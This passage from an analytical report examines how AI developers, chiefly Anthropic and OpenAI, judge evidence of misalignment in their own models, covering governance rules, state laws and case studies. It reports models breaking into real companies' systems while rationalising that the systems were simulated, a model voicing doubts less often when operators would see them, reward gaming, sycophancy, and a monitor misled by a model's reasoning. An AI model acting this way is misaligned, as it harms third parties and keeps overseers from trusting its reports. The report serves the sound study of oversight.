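Bank supervisors judged effective challenge by competence, incentives and influence. The team has the competence and probably some of the incentives, but its influence is uncertain, and it cannot stop a release. Version 3.4 doesn't mention the team and requires only "comprehensive internal feedback", so Anthropic could give the job to a friendlier group without changing the policy.

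Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model can quickly check a long argument for errors, and it has no financial stake in the company. But the policy warns that AI systems might one day manipulate the evidence used to judge their safety, and if Claude were misaligned, its review would be unreliable.

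### Strict rules for reviewers, none for deciders

Anthropic's policy bars an outside reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The same rule applies to the individuals who do the review and anyone above them in their organisation, and none of these people may be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company also tries to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

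No comparable rule applies to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the reviewers' rule applied to them, no founder and hardly any employee could hold either post, since almost all employees own shares or options.

Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because whoever runs the company will usually own some of it. But the cost of a delay is relevant only to the release decision, not to what a finding means, so Anthropic could ask people without shares to interpret the finding and leave the release decision to its executives. The executives would then have to overrule a written conclusion if they wanted to release the model based on a different interpretation.

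Such people could come from the trust. Its members hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July. According to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Under the normal procedure, however, it has no power over the ruling itself.

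Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. But Mowshowitz observes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Trustees who can't assess a transcript themselves will depend on the company to explain it, much as Enron's audit committee depended on Andersen.

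The people who make the ruling also help set the standard for it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In July, version 3.4 changed Anthropic's threshold for deciding that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Constant or slowing progress no longer meets the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend may simply continue. That argument is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet a month before Anthropic had to say, in its August Risk Report, whether it had met it. Outsiders cannot know how much the upcoming report influenced the change.

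Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Any such report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people who complain and not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. These rules help against concealment, but an employee who only thinks that the executives read an ambiguous finding too favorably has no violation to report.

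### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work in much the same way. Staff test a model and write reports on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

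OpenAI's board has a clearer role than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

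Under the same commitments, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. None of the other developers has a rule that comes as close to addressing the deciders' conflict of interest. OpenAI's rule would rule out the argument that a delay would hurt quarterly results, but it doesn't stop a director from owning shares or hoping for good news. The agents in Moore's experiments favoured their clients even after the experimenters told them to be as impartial as they could.

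The committee also depends on someone to bring it the disputed finding. If the testers, the advisory group and the chief executive all accept that a bad instruction explains the deleted logs, the directors may see only one reassuring sentence and have no reason to ask for the transcripts.

The framework sets firm thresholds for what a model can do in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It lists hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards as areas for further research, without fixed thresholds. A sign of misalignment can therefore weaken the case that a powerful model's safeguards are good enough, but it does not trigger anything by itself.

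### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses tests meant to detect early when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches that level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must judge it adequate before release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced AI research. An earlier version named several councils that might serve as the governance body. This arrangement is vaguer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because an outsider can't tell which individuals would make a given ruling, or what they own.

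Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for misalignment.

xAI took a different approach in the *Risk Management Framework* it published in August 2025. It set a numerical limit in advance: a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A number fixed beforehand leaves executives little room to reinterpret the result. But half is a very lenient limit, and a model could pass the test and still deceive people in situations that MASK doesn't cover.

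| Developer and date of text | Tests and first draft | Internal criticism | Final decision | Who can reverse it | Rule on the deciders' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Colleagues, in practice including the stress-testing team | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | None for the two deciders; trustees hold no equity |
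| OpenAI, April 2025, with commitments of October 2025 | Internal staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Directors must disregard shareholders' returns on safety matters |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal staff | Governance body | Governance body | Nobody named | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | Nobody named | None |

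"None" refers only to the safety rules. Large companies also have general codes on conflicts of interest, but those mainly cover private dealings, such as an employee awarding a contract to a relative. Owning shares in one's employer does not normally violate such a code, since the company itself pays people in shares.

### What a ruling now triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models if it judged its safeguards inadequate, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

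Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting and had been pushing for the change for about a year, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work.

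Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the policy, unlike vaguer statements about not advancing AI capabilities, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more favourable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

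The change could increase or reduce bias. A commitment made in advance works like the registration of a drug trial, because it fixes the consequence before anyone knows which result would be convenient. Without it, the people with the most at stake decide how to respond when a pause would harm them most.

But an automatic penalty also gives the people who make the ruling more to lose from an adverse one. In the earlier worked example, doubling the loss from a needless delay would raise the probability needed to justify acting from 20% to 33%. This matters most when the evidence is open to interpretation. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds, and admitted that such rulings had become "more subjective than we would like". When a ruling is subjective and a "yes" brings a heavy penalty, whoever decides would be tempted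 to say "no".

One later decision fits this second argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because evidence of acceleration arrives late. Under the new rules, the announcement triggers plans to log and monitor all important AI development, test models more systematically for misalignment and publish the results. The old rules might have required much stronger safeguards before the company could continue. One case isn't enough to establish that less demanding requirements made Anthropic more candid, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such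 things.

The ruling may also not have triggered the outside review that the policy requires. That duty applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concludes with some uncertainty that this model has not crossed it. The company can therefore have met the threshold even if none of its models has. Anthropic has sought outside reviews anyway, but not always on its policy's terms, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. For a review of the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic kept the right to veto publication but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

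In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match them. Commercial pressure is greatest in a close race, but neither promise applies if one of the developers in that race is careless.

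Developers can stop without a rule. Under its policy, Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company was pausing some training and evaluations. The same outlet reported that OpenAI had paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's framework covers that case by calling for a halt to development at the "critical" level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

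Outsiders can only ask a company to do more than its written rules require. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would do the same until an outside review of Anthropic's own incidents was complete. Anthropic's policy did not require it to agree.

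### What laws and agreements add

Most of the new American rules require a developer to have a procedure and follow it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably cover an executive who sincerely blames a bad instruction for the deleted logs and has a reasonable argument for it.

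SB 53 comes closest to the ruling in its definition of a serious incident. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that deleted a log in a staged test wouldn't count. If it deleted one in real use, the developer would first have to decide whether the model had meant to deceive anyone and whether the risk had materially risen. The duty to report therefore starts only after the company has made the judgment that its own interest could affect.

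New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have examined a developer's ruling on that risk. Amendments negotiated with the governor brought the law closer to California's, which has no such ban.

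Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the other two laws, it relies on the developers' own frameworks, so auditors will probably check mainly whether a company followed its framework. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual review of this kind, which under its policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that the right people had signed the ruling without judging whether the model was misaligned.

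The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, adds outside auditors at the federal level. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know all the standards. They will also hire the auditors themselves, which was the central weakness of Gujarat's old system. Contracts that the companies will help write will largely determine whether the auditors judge the evidence or only the paperwork.

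The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets more rules for the decision itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must define in advance what level of risk they would accept, and may proceed only if they determine that the model is within it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Companies should also give staff who assess risks enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge them without bias, although the code doesn't ban those staff from owning company shares.

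The developer still makes the determination under the code, but public authorities can override it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of such models. It can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In June the US government intervened directly by restricting foreign access to Fable 5, but it had no settled procedure for judging evidence of misalignment.

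The Commission's power mainly concerns models on the European market. Anthropic expects in its policy that sabotage will first become a danger in models that AI companies use heavily for their own work, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A developer can use such a model for months before selling it, and during that time the developer judges the evidence of misalignment almost entirely by itself.

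## What developers have done with findings about their own models

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests. It described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but withdrew that judgment less than six weeks later. The case is the fullest public record of a developer judging evidence of misalignment in its own models, because Anthropic published both assessments and much of the work in between.

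### The first reading

In each test, a model had to find a piece of hidden information in a fictional company's computers. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. The main evidence was the chain of thought, in which the models often described what they found as simulated. The company also took "cautious optimism" from the newest of the three models, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Fortune (2026) repeated both points the next day.

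The same post contained evidence for a harsher reading. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet it was using was not real. Anthropic disclosed these facts but gave them little weight in its conclusion. Similarly, the Cochrane review of drug trials found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

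### What changed the verdict

By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems alongside the security failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the full assessment followed on September 9. The assessment calls the two problems biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, or continuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they said they believed.

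The researchers first reread the chain of thought, concentrating on Mythos 5, whose run worried them most. They then showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the run, one at a time, and asked whether that piece came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the pieces. During the run, the model had clearly treated such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

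This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly but never asked the original model, which left it open in 27% of its actions. But when it did take a position, it almost always chose "simulated". The evidence was apparently clear enough for the model to recognise, but not during the task.

The next method tested the July explanation more directly. Researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited the evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs of a real system should have made it more careful. With stronger signs at the point where it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs.

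The belief affected what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one instead. It seems to have needed near-certainty before accepting the unwelcome answer, like the people Gilovich describes who ask "Must I believe this?" A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum contributed to its biased reading of the evidence.

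Researchers paused the run at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It answered that it might be 27% of the time when they described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

The internal measurements were weaker evidence. One tool turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions contained a sign that the surroundings were real. Other descriptions portrayed the model as "building a justification for continuing", but it was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have been describing that text. The tool can also produce false details. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive, and the case against the July reading would be nearly as strong without them.

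The other two models had gone wrong differently. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. The July reading is still partly right here, since the model was mistaken about the scope of its task. But it almost never checked, and when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had.

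The third model was the one that had stopped by itself, which was the main reason for optimism in July. When researchers reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A small chance at each point could still make an eventual stop likely over a long run, but only if each decision were largely independent of the last. Anthropic doesn't know whether that is so, and the original stop may have been mostly luck.

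### The wider search

The July review covered 141,006 test runs. An AI agent had picked out the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. On September 2, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said in its reply to Congress whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

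Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude recognising the problem. In a separate test, Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had also relied on the model's written claim that nothing was real. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

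Hiding the excuse from the reader is a form of blinding and takes almost no effort, but it should not replace a reading that includes the model's reasoning. The same monitor would probably have missed the break-in by the internal research model if the model had not written about the harm it did. A developer could have one reader see the reasoning and another see only the actions, then examine the cases where they disagree.

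### A warning sign within the noise

Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not indicate misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that could not be solved within its stated limits. It has since added one.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out and also discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a small warning sign, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

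This is a clearer example of commercial pressure on an ambiguous finding than the July post. Anthropic's evidence that the boundary tasks made the model lazy was also weak, and it chose the version that customers would prefer. The choice was reasonable given what it knew. But a difference within the noise doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe, because the test could have missed a real difference. Anthropic could have run more tests before choosing.

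Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company says it will not accept this sort of compromise with more powerful models.

### "Not a new kind" of misalignment

Anthropic still maintains that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment. Each involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, with no sign of hidden goals, coordination with other copies or attempts to escape oversight. Earlier system cards had described milder cases of both problems. For instance, a model in one business simulation justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

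Classifying the break-ins as a known kind of misalignment is defensible, but the line between a new problem and a worse case of an old one is not sharp. Where Anthropic draws it matters because its August report, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats known and unknown misalignment separately and judges the expected harm from the known kind to be low. Treating the break-ins as known leaves that structure in place. NASA's engineers accepted O-ring damage in a similar way, because each case looked like a slightly worse version of the last. Anthropic partly guards against this gradual acceptance by conceding that the incidents changed its view of how much harm known problems can do.

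Anthropic reports that the models never tried to conceal what they had done, but Mythos 5 admitted possible harm twice as often when it thought the operators would not see the answer. Keeping quiet about a doubt is less serious than destroying evidence, but it is still a reason to be wary of what the model tells its operators.

### Haste or interest

Anthropic attributes the July interpretation to haste. It began its review on July 23, found the three incidents the next day, told its testing partner and the companies it could reach on July 27, and published on July 30. The six days between finding the incidents and publishing were enough to read the transcripts but probably not to plan and run the later experiments.

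Haste explains why the analysis was thin, but not why it favoured the company. Anthropic could have written that it was too early to say whether the models were misaligned. Instead, its post ended with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, all of them to Anthropic's advantage. The company was less than four months from listing its shares, and a finding of misalignment would have been more damaging than a finding that a contractor had made a configuration error.

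But Anthropic also did things that a company simply following its interest would not have done. It told the public about the break-ins even though the companies it was able to reach in July had not noticed them. It published the facts that undermined its own reading, and it withdrew that reading in the month before it filed its prospectus, when a harmless explanation was worth even more. However, METR was about to examine the transcripts, and members of Congress had asked for the logs. Kunda's review suggests that people judge more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgments to others, so outside scrutiny may have improved the second reading without anyone acting cynically.

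A simpler explanation is that researchers rely on the kind of evidence they know best. Anthropic's researchers have more experience interpreting models' chains of thought and answers, so the company still trusts this evidence more than its newer methods. The researchers could have made the same mistake about a competitor's model for the same reason.

Dated drafts and internal comments from the last week of July would help distinguish these explanations. If nobody at Anthropic raised misalignment before publication, haste or habit is more likely. If someone did and an executive or a communications team softened the wording, self-interest is more likely. An experiment would be better still, though it would need transcripts from a new case because few specialists are unfamiliar with this one. Researchers could give two groups of specialists six days with the same transcripts, telling one group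 that the models were Anthropic's and the other that they were a rival's. If Anthropic's own staff were more lenient only when they thought the models were theirs, the deadline could not be the cause.

The direction of later corrections can also help reveal bias. Haste alone should produce first readings that are too harsh about as often as too lenient. If so, five corrections in a row would all make things look worse only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's recent corrections have tended to make things look worse. It repeatedly thought it had stopped nearly all the leaks that exposed models' reasoning to the training process, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and then found more. In August it also raised its February estimate of the risk from biological and chemical weapons, after discovering that its safety filters had not covered a large group of contractors. These corrections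 are imperfect evidence of bias because they came from oversights rather than misread findings, and oversights are usually bad news when discovered.

Anthropic reports in its August 31 post that automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, such as ones a model could cheat on, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Comparing the number of flags wrongly dismissed with the number wrongly upheld would show whether the reviewers were only overworked or also inclined to keep the tasks.

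### A rating that went up

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its own models in 2026, which suggests that commercial interest does not always determine a developer's judgment. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it gave Mythos Preview the same "very low" rating but judged it riskier than earlier models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

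According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic conceded in its August report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", which would have left the rating unchanged. Senior people argued for both options, and Anthropic chose the higher rating because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The report officially covered events only up to July 15, before Anthropic had found the break-ins. Anthropic could have left them out on that basis but took them into account. Merck, by contrast, kept to a cut-off date that left three heart attacks out of its article on Vioxx.

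The change came two weeks after Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures. Whoever decided the rating evidently thought the incidents were also evidence about the models.

There are reasons not to give the change too much weight. The incidents were already public, so keeping the old rating would have been hard to defend. The new rating also did little to constrain Anthropic, which Axios reports was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz points out that the company has no strict definition of "low" or "very low", and that its report already rated one component of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low. The overall risk can hardly be lower than the risk from one component. He would lean towards "medium".

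Other decisions disrupted Anthropic's work more. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imagined reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems during that time. It also restarted the training of the model that became Mythos 5 after a bug had taught an early version to misbehave. In these cases the company accepted bad news about its models and lost time over it. But the problems were fairly clear, and fixing them also improved the product, so these cases are weaker evidence of how it treats an ambiguous finding that would hold up a launch.

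### OpenAI and the flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model praise users' ideas indiscriminately, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By OpenAI's account, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update on the strength of the favourable results, and later called this "the wrong call".

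The release test was less independent of the training than it looked, because both rewarded much the same behaviour. People tend to like flattery, so a model that flatters them will do well when a company asks whether they like it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. User approval is also a commercial measure, which made it an especially poor reason to dismiss the testers' concerns.

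The testers were in a similar position to the Thiokol engineers, who couldn't prove that the cold would make the seals fail. OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone consciously put revenue first. A vague feeling that something is wrong will often be a false alarm, but a company can investigate it before release, for example by asking the testers for their worst transcripts and having other people rate them. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the user tests look good.

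Users noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. If a misaligned model behaved well in most conversations, the company would not learn of the problem so quickly.

### A model that repaired its own tests

Time pressure can affect the evidence as well as the decision. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that staff working under time pressure used the model, through the company's coding tool, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledges that this could let a misaligned model influence the system meant to measure it.

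Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, given what it knew about the model's alignment. This reasoning is partly circular, because some of that knowledge came from tests of the same model. It still has some value, because Anthropic also had other evidence, such as experience with earlier models and people's observations of this one in daily use. But METR (2026), reviewing a separate report on the model, doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. The system card warns that the problem could grow if teams under tight deadlines accept code they don't fully understand.

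A different model, or an older version that the company already trusts, could do the repairs. That might take longer, but it would at least stop a model from altering its own tests. Staff could also keep a small set of tests that no model may edit and compare the results with those from the other tests.

Time was short again in August, when Claude's review of the misalignment section of the Risk Report took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Claude called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the removal of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time. It published the report with the criticisms attached.

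In these cases, haste can itself reflect the company's interests. Wanting to disclose the July incidents quickly was admirable, but a launch date is usually a commercial choice. If a company sets a schedule that leaves no time to follow up a worrying result, its interests have influenced the judgment before anyone reads the evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Whether a finding is reported also depends on the loyalties of the people who could report it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

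The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak recalls being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Either account could be true, and both could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to protect confidential information, and a researcher can break a legitimate rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI could also have applied the rule more strictly because the information was unwelcome. The text of the policy, the messages to METR, and how the company treated other employees who shared similar information for commercial purposes would help settle the question. An outside investigator could examine these without publishing them.

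Other employees are affected whoever is right. At Boeing, fear of retaliation was a problem even where nobody could prove retaliation. An OpenAI researcher who is unsure what she may tell an outside assessor will probably now say less. Clear written permission to discuss safety findings with named assessors would protect both the researcher and the company's secrets.

Money can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares on these grounds, and it dropped the terms after the report. While the agreements were in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no concerns.

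### What a resignation can reveal

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the direction of AI as a whole. His warning that AI could kill everyone is evidence of what his colleagues feared, but not that Anthropic misread a particular test result. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, within a week of Opus 4.6's release. His public letter was more relevant to the question of pressure. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a ruling he thought was wrong.

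The number of resignations is a poor measure of how often a company ignores its specialists. People leave for many reasons, and most employees who disagree with a decision probably never resign over it. Those who write public letters are not typical of people who leave, let alone those who stay.

Resignations can still change later judgments. Suppose 8 of the 20 people on an alignment team are sceptical of the company's reassurances, and half of the sceptics leave. The proportion of sceptics falls from 40% to 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The team may then agree more readily that a finding is harmless, and executives could mistake that agreement for stronger evidence. A developer could reduce the problem by asking departing staff for written objections to specific rulings, passing these to the board, and guaranteeing that objecting won't affect their equity.

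### Why these cases cannot rank the companies

Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it has published the most about its own mistakes. They therefore cannot show which developer judges its models most fairly. A company that misread ten findings and published eight of them would look four times as bad as one that misread twenty and published two, even though it made half as many mistakes.

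Mowshowitz found several of the failures described in the August Risk Report alarming, but he thought better of Anthropic for disclosing them, assuming it was not withholding much worse ones. Critics who treat every disclosure as proof that a company is unusually careless give its competitors a reason to disclose less.

A fair comparison would need the same information from every developer, including findings that turned out to be harmless. A good start would be for each developer to report how many times in the past year a model used inside the company acted outside the limits set for it, which is one of the questions Casar says Anthropic left unanswered. Developers would have to count these events in the same way, and someone outside each company would have to check its count.

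## When outsiders read the same evidence

Several times since 2025, an outside organisation has examined the evidence behind a developer's judgment of its own models, and both the organisation and the developer have published their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier AI models, has done most of these reviews. It has usually accepted the developer's conclusion but criticised the argument for it.

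### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic had shared its drafts with METR, including the passages it planned to leave out of the public version. Both organisations revised their documents during the review, so their published verdicts are closer than two independent readings would have been. METR also warned that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

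The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. METR again agreed, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of new models are misaligned and that a test wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the test catches 80% of misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 4%, so the developer learns very little beyond the 5% it started with.

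To assess Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used outside research and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, as well as evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, so readers can see what the revision changed.

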